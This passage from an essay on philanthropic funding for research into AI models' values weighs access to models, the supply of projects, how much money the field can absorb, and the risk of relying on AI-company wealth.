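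Access is the hardest shortage for a donor to fix. An outsider can collect a thousand responses from Claude but can't retrain it on a different constitution and compare the results. Samyani and Jozdien found that results on one model may not carry over to another, so open models are only a partial substitute. A company can grant access at little expense, and lack of cash isn't what stops it from hiring more people. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand.

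A shortage of good questions is less likely to be the bottleneck, since Forethought's list of open questions is already long. Turning one of them into a study that could change a company's mind is harder, but researchers need funding to spend time on that.

Funders could probably find good projects on values for an extra $10 million next year, if somebody had time to read the applications. There probably aren't enough good projects to absorb an extra $500 million, and that much money might attract people who rename their existing work to qualify. Charitable giving from AI fortunes may soon reach tens of billions of dollars a year, so funders could usefully spend some of the $10 million now on reviewers, training and agreements with companies about access.

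They also have reason not to let the field depend entirely on that money. Chen asked people who work on AI safety funding how likely it was that the leading companies would lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One reported that Claude's estimate was 10 per cent, but that their own guess would have been higher. Another thought a crash might not matter much, because funding would be less useful if AI progress had slowed. That may be true of work on preventing an imminent catastrophe, but it is less true of work on the assistants people already use, because people would still use them for everyday tasks after a crash.
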